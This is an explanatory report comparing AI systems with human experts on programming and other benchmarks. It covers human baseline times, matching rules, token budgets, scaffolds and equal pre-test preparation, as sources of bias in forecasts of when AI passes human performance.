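In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect over a longer period. They recreated an old AtCoder contest and ran agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on it for up to 72 hours. They compared the agents' best solutions so far with those of the original contestants after the same elapsed time. The agents improved quickly but plateaued within a day, while the ten best contestants kept improving and overtook both agents within days.

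Liu and colleagues judge whether an agent uses its time well by comparing it with a baseline that takes the best of repeated independent attempts. Among n + m attempts of the same kind, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of m with odds of n to m. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a 400-point Elo lead, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points. In a wider test of four agents on 14 problems, several beat this baseline at first, but all fell below it at the largest budgets. Human contestants, by contrast, gained more from each doubling of their time than from the one before.

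These curves probably exaggerate the AI's early lead and the human lead at the end. A contestant with ten days doesn't hurry on the first, so their score after a few hours understates what they could do with a deadline of a few hours. The human lead at the end is exaggerated because the human group contains only the ten best performers in the contest, while the agents' curves rate ordinary single sessions, even though anyone with three days could run many sessions in parallel. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues found that splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than using them all in one, enough to win about 82% of comparisons.

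A hiring test at Anthropic avoids the pacing problem because its candidates face a real deadline. In the test, which Hume describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, engineers speed up a program on a simulated chip, and fewer clock cycles mean a better score. Claude Opus 4.5 needed 1,790 cycles in an ordinary two-hour session, about the same as the best human result in two hours, after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable. With a scaffold that used more computation, it reached 1,579 cycles in two hours and 1,487 in 11.5 hours. An improved scaffold later brought the count down to 1,363.

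The fastest human solution, written without a time limit, was substantially better than any of these when Hume wrote. So Opus 4.5 had passed the best human with a two-hour limit but not without a limit. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's claim that the model outscored every candidate relied on choosing the best of several parallel attempts, which no candidate could do.

#### People with AI assistants

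The best two-hour human result on Anthropic's test came from someone who had used Claude 4 heavily. RE-Bench also allowed its experts to use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. A human marker set with AI help rises whenever the AI tools improve. AI passes it only when a person adds nothing to what the AI can do alone, which happens much later than matching an unaided expert.

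*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents for business tasks, compares its agent with two people who could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8 for about four hours. The agent, which also ran on Opus 4.8, trailed the better of the two on most tasks, so human guidance still seems to have added something. If anything, the comparison favoured the agent, because its score was the mean of three successful builds and excluded failed ones. But with only two people, one unusually good or bad participant could change the result.

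### Where time horizons get their human times

A time horizon measures AI by how long tasks take humans, so errors in the human times become errors in the AI's score. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, they timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience, mostly graduates of leading universities. These professionals are probably faster than the average engineer, which shortens the recorded times and lowers the models' horizons.

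The contractors were also new to the projects, which has the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real problems from METR's own software and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If maintainers are the human standard, horizons measured in contractor time are 5 to 18 times too long. If horizons double every 207 days, correcting for this would make the estimated crossing 16 to 28 months later. The factor comes from only four problems, so it is rough.

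#### Failed attempts

Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues calculated task lengths from the successes alone. If half the people finish a task in four hours and the rest give up after eight, its recorded length is four hours. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures because many seemed to come from boredom, missing expertise or a pay scheme that rewarded people for giving up early. But excluding them makes tasks look shorter than they are and so understates the models' abilities. The bias is greatest for long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time, so it also makes progress look slower.

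Fitting the same curve to the human attempts gives people a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. By that figure, o3 had already passed them with a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme makes the human figure artificially low. Raising the human threshold from 1.5 to 8 hours would delay the crossing by about 16 months at the same doubling time, without any change in human skill.

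#### Estimated times

For 21 tasks, Kwa and colleagues had to rely on researchers' estimates. AISI, which timed experts on over a third of its cybersecurity tasks, says its estimates for the rest could be too high or too low. What this does to the measured speed depends on whether the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose

recorded time = c × (true time)^a

A value of c other than 1 multiplies every horizon by a constant and changes only the dates. The exponent a changes the measured speed, because a true doubling time of D months appears as D/a. If experts underestimate long tasks more than short ones, a is below 1 and progress looks slower than it is. With a = 0.8, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months would really be about 3.8 months.

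SWE-bench Verified shows the opposite error. Kwa and colleagues tested four problems that annotators had said would take under 15 minutes, and people new to the code took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. For two problems in the 1-to-4-hour group, the estimates were about right. Underestimating the times for only the easy problems makes weak models look weaker and progress look faster. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. For 2024 models, it doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks also differ, so the human times may not explain the whole difference.

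Readers can trace such errors only if testers describe the human test. McCaslin and colleagues ask testers to report at least how many people took part, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full marks, a report must also describe how the testers recruited and motivated participants, how long participants actually spent on a typical question, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. They refer readers to Wei and colleagues (2025) for advice on running such studies.

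### Three ways to match people and AI

#### Equal conditions

This rule gives both sides the same time, tools and information. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best contestant scored 498.27.

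The rule is easy to check and suits contests, but it doesn't specify the amount of computation, which can decide the result. On the 2025 problems, a smaller model from the same project scored 291 by itself and 468 with a method that repeatedly generates, tests and improves solutions. The gold threshold was 438.3. OpenAI's system at the 2026 AtCoder finals also had a scaffold for using more computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

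#### Equal cost

An equal-budget rule lets each side spend the same amount of money, which is closer to the choice an employer faces. Kwa and colleagues put an engineer's time at about $144 an hour and found that over 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have. Under this rule, those models could have made many more attempts.

Comparing AI and humans at equal cost doesn't always favour AI. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,300, mostly for the use of other companies' models. That would pay an engineer at $144 an hour for about nine hours. One win is weak evidence that the agent is better than people in general. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном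 соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent's rating over several contests corresponded to only 66th place among active users.

#### Best against best

The last rule compares AI's score under the best available elicitation with the highest score any person has achieved, whatever the time or cost. It suits questions about whether AI can do something no human can. Its weakness is that either score could still rise.

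#### One example, three dates

Suppose a test of programming skill has these properties:

- An expert scores 50 points in two hours and gains 10 with each doubling of time, up to 100 points at 64 hours.
- A beginner scores 20 points in two hours and gains 5 with each doubling, up to 40 points at 32 hours.
- The AI available at year 0 scores 40 points in a two-hour run. Each doubling of its computation adds 5 points, up to a total of 30, and new models add 20 points a year.
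- Two hours of work cost $300 for the expert, $150 for the beginner and $37.50 for the AI.

Under equal conditions, everyone gets two hours, and the AI reaches the expert's 50 points half a year after year 0. At equal cost, the AI gets the expert's $300, which buys eight times the computation and adds 15 points, so the AI passed the expert three months before year 0. When both are measured at their best, the AI scores 70 points at year 0 and the expert scores 100, so the AI needs another year and a half to catch up.

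| Rule | AI passes the beginner | AI passes the expert | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal conditions | Year −1.0 | Year 0.5 | 1.5 years |
| Equal cost | Year −1.5 | Year −0.25 | 1.25 years |
| Best against best | Year −1.5 | Year 1.5 | 3 years |

The crossing takes twice as long in the best-against-best comparison as under equal conditions because the expert uses extra time much better than the beginner. The equal-cost result assumes that the AI's price stays the same. If it falls, the same money buys more computation every year and the crossing gets shorter.

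As with mixed tests of AI, using different rules for the beginner and expert markers can give a crossing time that no single rule would produce. Here, testing the beginner under equal conditions and the expert under best against best would give 2.5 years. The mismatch can go unnoticed when the human scores come from different studies, as they did for ImageNet's amateurs and trained annotator.

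## How much ability is still untapped in current models?

A model may score below its potential because testers give it too little computation or use that computation poorly. One 2026 study looked at the first problem by raising token budgets far above the usual limits, and another looked at the second by replacing plain scaffolds with commercial ones.

### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues, all at AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five benchmarks. They added AISI's existing results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. The six models ran in the same simple scaffold with the same prompts.

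Each attempt in the main test could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, either refining its last one or trying a different approach. After each submission, the model was told whether the answer was right in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other. Every model made five attempts at each task in each condition.

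The gains below show how much higher performance is at the study's token limits than at the upper end of the limits in published tests, averaged over models and both conditions. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of doublings between the two limits.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
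| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because its usual limit was already close to the study's limit. Models gained almost as much per doubling on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath, and all six were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the study used only 12 problems, so solving one more raises a model's score by about 8 points.

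The tiny gains on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench are weak evidence of a ceiling on ability. To avoid wasting tokens, McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when a model submitted three equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended 92% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and all of them on HealthBench. The models stopped producing new answers long before they used up their tokens, so a method that made them search more widely might have used the budget better.

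One such method is to split the budget for one long attempt among ten independent attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. This raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The increases were only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench, where an attempt needs many tokens to make any progress.

The HealthBench increase is probably too large. An AI judge scored the answers, and when McFadyen and colleagues checked it against two stronger judges, 17% of its scores were too high by more than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, and 18% were too low by as much. The researchers expect these errors to cancel out, but counting the best of ten answers favours those that the judge overrated, which still raises the result.

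### Why newer models usually gain more

To find out what had improved from one model generation to the next, McFadyen and colleagues separated three quantities. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. *Efficiency* is how few tokens a model needs for the tasks within its reach, and *reliability* is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed. Their regressions imply the following changes from the oldest model to the newest, for tasks of average difficulty:

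| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Cybersecurity tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Newer models usually gain more from a large token budget, partly because they can solve harder tasks. As in AISI's cybersecurity tests, extra tokens help only with tasks that are not too hard for the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones.

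This pattern doesn't hold on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On the other three benchmarks in the table, gains were only weakly related to release date. So the steeper trend that AISI found at large budgets in cybersecurity may extend to mathematics and command-line work, but there is little sign of it in medical conversations.

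On all five main benchmarks, by contrast, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting their budget across ten independent attempts. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. These trends are rough correlations among six models, but they suggest that the untapped ability reached through independent attempts is shrinking while another kind grows. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, so the trends may not hold for later models.

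### The value of being told the answer is right

The condition with feedback can overstate what a model could do for a user. If each new answer has a 20% chance of being right, a model that gets up to five tries and is stopped at the first right answer scores 67%. A user who receives five different answers and can't check them is hardly better off than with one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether they were right and 8.3 when they didn't. The effect is clearer in the gains from repeated submission, measured from a model's first answer to its best result:

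| Benchmark | Without feedback (points) | With feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Questions on Humanity's Last Exam allow many short guesses, and models kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions. On FrontierMath, models made 90% of their gain within three submissions.

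Even the success rates without feedback are generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, the rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a right answer kept it.

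The usable gain depends on whether the user can check the result. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, so feedback is realistic for software and cybersecurity. Someone who asks a hard history question usually can't check the answer, so the usable gain for such questions is closer to 8.3 points than to 15.5, and may be below 8.3.

### Commercial scaffolds against plain ones

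In February 2026, METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, keeping the token budget fixed and changing only the scaffold. Its own scaffold for Opus 4.5 was a plain ReAct loop, and for GPT-5 it was the more complex Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals.

METR checked whether the differences could be due to chance by randomly resampling the results, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is significant by the usual standard, which requires a share above 97.5% or below 2.5%. Earlier tests with other Anthropic and OpenAI models hadn't shown major improvements over METR's scaffolds either.

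METR gives several reasons why the products might do better than this:

- *Tokens.* Claude Code may need a larger budget than ReAct. METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 from 8 million tokens to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed.
- *The model.* OpenAI also makes a version of GPT-5 specially for Codex, which METR didn't test. The METR researcher doubts that it would more than double the horizon.
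- *The set-up.* METR's adaptations of the products were rough, and extra prompts against giving up early might have helped moderately.
- *The purpose.* People usually check on these products as they work, while METR's tasks run without anyone present.

The transcripts contain mistakes that better prompting might prevent. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but still submitted it.

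The test also slightly favours METR's scaffolds, because each product was compared with the one that preliminary results had suggested suits its model better, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The products could still have a moderate advantage. If a better match between model and product doubled the horizon, that would equal about four months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

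### The dispute over an "overhang"

In the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, Gabriel Alfour argued that the elicitation gap, which he calls an "overhang", is large and underestimated. The debate under the post dates from the months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Alfour notes that people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release, as they learned to prompt it and build scaffolds around it. Developers now put far more effort into the next model than into studying existing ones, so each model probably still has undiscovered abilities when its successor arrives. People also tend to treat unknown abilities as if they didn't exist, and so underestimate how much ability is untapped.

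The commenter who gave the most detailed reply thinks the gap has probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. They argue that reinforcement learning now brings out much of the easily reached ability, at least on tasks and inference budgets similar to those used in training. Spending at least as much on inference as a human worker would earn might produce results 6 to 12 months early, but the cost would make this somewhat impractical. The commenter accepts that the gap may be larger for messy real-world tasks whose results are hard to check.

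The two sides disagree less than it first appears about whether the gap is growing. Alfour responded that it had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, and that the main point was how consistently people underestimate it.

#### What the two studies say about it

METR's comparison is evidence against one of Alfour's claims, that coding products such as Claude Code do much better mainly because of their scaffolding. Alfour had discounted METR's earlier work because METR isn't in the business of building coding agents. But products from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are in that business, gave no clear advantage on METR's tasks.

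The budget study gives Alfour more support. A few simple changes that work with any model added about 12 points on two difficult benchmarks, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. The study doesn't show that developers were unaware of the ability, because it compares its results with the limits in published tests. Its results are also compatible with the reply, whose claim of a small gap covers only budgets like those used in training.

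Neither study can test Alfour's broadest claim, because it concerns methods that people haven't discovered yet. Another commenter asked for an example of a task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation. Alfour named only general methods, such as better prompting, and argued that failing to think of an example proves little, since people will know much more about using models in three years. That is a fair point, but it is consistent with almost any amount of untapped ability. Trying the best current methods on old models would be more informative.

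The estimate of 6 to 12 months fits some fields better than others. In cybersecurity, AISI's twentyfold increase in tokens produced a gain equal to about 13 months of progress at the usual doubling time, slightly more than the commenter expected. On METR's mostly software tasks, a fourfold increase barely improved Opus 4.5's performance. We can't convert the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam into months without knowing how fast scores on the same questions rise each year.

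The budgets so far are also well below human wages. For The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of up to 100 million tokens and a cost cap of about $80. That would pay an engineer for about half an hour at the $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assumed. According to the reply, little room is left because GPT-5 is already fairly expensive to run. But as another commenter objected, a high price doesn't show that more spending would add little. On AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

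### How elicitation becomes part of training

The claim about reinforcement learning depends on developers now doing the eliciting themselves, during training. They train models on tasks that need tools and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Attempts that include a plan or a test succeed more often, so models learn to plan and test habitually, without the scaffolds that once had to make them do it.

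Suppose a model scores 40% in a simple scaffold and 60% in the best one. After more training of this kind, it scores 58% in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best one. A fixed protocol that uses the simple scaffold would show an 18-point improvement, but the best available result has risen by only 2 points. Most of the apparent progress is ability that people could already get from the old model by using the best scaffold. The gap between the scaffolds has shrunk from 20 points to 4.

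In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) looked for the point at which a more elaborate scaffold, or harness, stops helping. They used MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions with human leaderboards, and kept the model, hardware and time limit the same in each comparison. With the simplest scaffold, the model could only write a complete program and receive the error message if the program failed. With the next one, it could open files, run code and fix mistakes by itself.

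Direct access to files and code had by far the largest effect, and adding more to the setup brought no significant gain. Four strategies for choosing which earlier solution to build on did about equally well. In the simplest setup, the model worked in one continuous 24-hour session with a few basic tools. It won a medal 55.7% of the time on a set of 14 competitions and beat about two thirds of human entries on average. Letting the model delegate work to helpers lowered the medal rate to 45.2%. With three parallel sessions the rate was 52.4%, but it was only 33.3% when the sessions could message each other.

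The parallel sessions had the same selection problem as repeated answers without feedback. Their best submissions beat 71.8% of human entries on average, but the ones the model selected as best beat only 67.8%. Some of the extra ability went unused because the model didn't reliably select its best submission.

Brilliantov and colleagues then compared their simple scaffold with four published ones built for this kind of work. The simple scaffold matched or beat the others with every leading model they tried. An elaborate scaffold did better only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and even then the confidence intervals for the medal rates overlapped. The published scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage because their designers hadn't tuned them for these models.

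Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models as coding agents has replaced hand-built scaffolding. They didn't test one model before and after such training, so other differences between strong and weak models could explain the result. The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of DeepSeek V4's preview and final versions, in which the final versions gained more from access to files and code. Training may therefore make basic tools more valuable while making elaborate coordination unnecessary. A fixed protocol without tools would miss much of that improvement.

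#### When training can't replace the scaffold

Experiments with small models show that training a model doesn't always give it the ability that a scaffold adds. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained a student model to imitate a teacher made up of a same-sized model plus a scaffold. On problems with nested brackets and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, the student did worse than the teacher, even with more training and different kinds of training data.

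Modular arithmetic gave the opposite result. A model trained to write longer chains of reasoning matched and eventually beat a model that wrote shorter chains but had a search procedure and a checker. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often either case occurs in practice. But they do show that a better score in a simple scaffold may not include everything a good scaffold would add.

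### Tasks with less training behind them

If training elicits latent ability, the largest gaps between latent and elicited performance should remain where developers have trained models least. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by comparing different kinds of software tasks. On the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.6 points higher with an elaborate scaffold called OpenHands than with the minimal mini-SWE-agent, but a stronger model gained only 5.5 points.

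Hu and colleagues also tested ten open-weight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on newer, more open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program from scratch. On these tasks, complex scaffolds helped strong models more than weak ones, which couldn't use them reliably. A modest scaffold built by Hu and colleagues beat the minimal one by 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Better file-handling tools and task-specific helpers gave the steadiest gains, while general-purpose helpers and compressing the record of earlier work could lower scores.

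This seems to contradict Brilliantov and colleagues, but the two studies define simple and complex scaffolds differently. Brilliantov and colleagues built their simple scaffold on OpenCode, which Hu and colleagues used as their example of a complex one. Both results are consistent with good file tools helping a lot and layers of coordination adding little. Hu and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning mode, which may have made scaffolds look more useful than they normally are.

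A higher score from a better scaffold doesn't always mean that the model can do new tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares scaffolds before and after automatic optimisation, with different numbers of attempts per task. An optimised scaffold could beat stronger measures with one attempt per task but fall behind them with many. Overall gains could also hide weak results on hard tasks. If a crossing estimate is based on single attempts, a scaffold may therefore appear to extend a model's ability when it has mainly made success more consistent.

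Outside software, the effects of scaffolds vary widely. *Mingbird* (2026) cites Starace's comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. The choice of scaffold changed the same model's score by up to 28 points. This gap is larger than the recent differences on software repair, but one extreme value is weak evidence of the typical effect.

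*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a smaller test in banking, in which four models applied conduct rules to 156 cases in each of five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, accuracy differed by less than 5 percentage points between scaffolds. But Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second pass reviewed its work and 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. DeepSeek-V4-flash's accuracy also varied significantly between scaffolds, while DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's did not. This difference fits the idea that training builds in gains that previously required elicitation, but the evidence that scaffolds affect some models more than others fell just short of statistical significance.

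For fields like these, the reply to Alfour proposes a rough upper bound by assuming that, with good elicitation, a model could do as well on messy tasks as on the kinds of task it was trained for. If a model completes ten-hour programming tasks but only two-hour bookkeeping tasks, the bound on its bookkeeping would be ten hours. The difference is 2.3 doublings, or about 10 months at METR's doubling time for mostly software tasks. The true gap would be smaller if the model lacks knowledge that bookkeeping requires. The bound could also be too low, because a model may have an unusual strength in some narrow field that exceeds its programming ability, and nobody would look for it.

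## Which basis should a forecast use?

Nobody can measure latent capability directly, so a forecaster has to choose which kind of elicited performance to extrapolate. The choice can matter a lot. Pimpale and colleagues' low- and high-elicitation forecasts of when AI would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified were almost two years apart.

### The case for a fixed protocol

When every model gets the same prompts, tools, scaffold and budget, a newer model can't score higher just because its testers tried harder. Other people can repeat the test for as long as the developer keeps the model available. Trends are also easier to fit because the test conditions stay the same. A record of best-available scores jumps whenever someone publishes a better scaffold, so a trend line fitted to it partly reflects when people worked on the benchmark.

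Despite these advantages, scores may be too low. AISI limits each attempt in its cybersecurity suite to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what frontier models can do. But these choices let it compare models over time and still estimate the horizons of the leading models, which would otherwise have too few failures for an estimate.

Comparability is the better of these reasons. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time too. The cap caused the failures, so the capped horizon measures what a model can do with 2.5 million tokens, which depends partly on how efficiently it uses them. Harder tasks would produce failures even without a cap, and AISI is developing some.

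A fixed protocol can also favour some models over others. Its designers may have tuned the prompts on one developer's models, or chosen a tool-call format that rarely appeared in the training of another developer's models. Testing every model under two or three protocols would show how much this matters. If the crossing takes about as long under each, the choice of protocol mainly affects the estimated dates of the crossing.

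### The case for best-available elicitation

People who use AI don't have to follow a tester's protocol. If a better scaffold lets a company use a model to do its accounts, the model's failure in a plain scaffold is weak evidence about the future of accounting. This is a strong argument for using the best results anyone has obtained to answer questions about the effects of AI.

Protocols also become outdated, because the same token limit cuts off more attempts as models take on longer tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compare a tight token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. AISI's frontier trend was about 60% steeper when the budget was 20 times as large. This is a serious objection to low limits, but not to testing all models the same way. A tester can give every model a generous limit, and the main drawback is the money it costs, since older models gain little from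 it.

The highest published score is also a flawed basis, because people put more effort into some models than others. They may build dozens of scaffolds for a model that leads for a year, but hardly any for one that is replaced after six weeks. Some of the measured progress then comes from differences in effort.

Scaffolds tuned to one benchmark weaken the main argument for best-available scores. If a scaffold exploits the way a benchmark is built, its high score doesn't show what people can do with the model elsewhere. Tests on other tasks can help show whether a scaffold's gains carry over. Huang and Yang's Olympiad scaffold, for example, also did well at a university competition held after its release.

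The upward bias from reporting the highest score also grows with the number of entries. With equally good scaffolds and independent errors of about 5 points, the best of 5 entries will overstate the true score by about 6 points on average, and the best of 100 by about 13. If a benchmark attracts 5 entries in its first year and 100 in its third, the record rises by about 7 points even though nothing has improved. A second test on fresh tasks would remove the bias, but leaderboards rarely require one.

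### Giving every model the same preparation

Both approaches test models as their developers release them, and developers prepare models for tests to different degrees. Some include exam-style questions in the training data, and others choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They can do this without leaking the test itself into the training data. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a classifier on those scores and uses it to filter a much larger collection.

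In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first released in 2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt propose evening out the differences by giving every model the same preparation. They studied 56 base models, which are pretrained but not yet instruction-trained, with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

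They compared models from before and after November 2023 by fitting the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the score from guessing. Scores stay at r until log C reaches c, then rise at a rate set by α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal training compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

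Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same material before testing them. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions taken from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared. The researchers also created a similar lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning both groups further removed the difference.

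Two more tests, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), suggest that the newer models had learned to choose from options listed in a question. Testers usually score these tests by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, and the newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers listed the options in the question, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

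| Test | Gap at equal compute (points) | Gap after equal preparation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, with listed options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, with listed options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

So the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but didn't necessarily know more. Larger training runs still raised scores, but θ doesn't capture that improvement because it compares models at equal compute. Most of the apparent progress in using compute efficiently disappeared, as the improvement in the best scores for a given amount of compute shrank about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K. Estimates of efficiency progress that rely on direct scores may be partly inflated for the same reason.

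Equal preparation also made a sudden jump in ability more gradual. Older models did little better than guessing on MMLU until training compute reached about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the improvement began at 5.6 × 10^20 operations, about one twenty-third as much. A straight line fitted to scores against the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation, up from 63% before fine-tuning. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 23 is about two years of growth. A forecaster who had fine-tuned the models could have predicted the improvement from much smaller models.

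Hundreds of thousands of examples may teach a skill as well as elicit it. In the elicitation experiments, a single demonstration or 29 worked solutions were sometimes enough. Giving every model the same large set of examples therefore measures what it can do after a given amount of training, which may exceed the latent capability that a small budget can elicit. Performance after equal training is arguably the right quantity for comparing pretraining methods.

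#### Follow-up work

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026; first released in July 2025) extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion weights. It tested whether different benchmarks rank the models in the same order, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 when the models were given equal preparation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

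Some of this agreement may come from the choice of benchmarks. The researchers left out six on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They still consider direct testing useful for judging how well a model works as released.

A weakness of the method is that its results depend on the choice of training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model first trains on that example by reinforcement learning. It then trains on the test questions without the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Changing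 the example altered the result by less than a point.

With this preparation, most of the gains from published reasoning-training methods disappeared. Versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with such methods had averaged 27 points above the base model, but that gap nearly vanished. The version trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 kept an advantage, so it had probably learned something the base model lacked.

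Equal preparation can also decide whether a model reaches a human marker. Wang and Heckel found that base models scored poorly at diagnosis from patient records when tested directly, but did about as well as doctors after preparation. Practising on the test questions could have inflated such results. To check for this in mathematics, the researchers let models practise on half of the questions, and scores on the other half were nearly the same.

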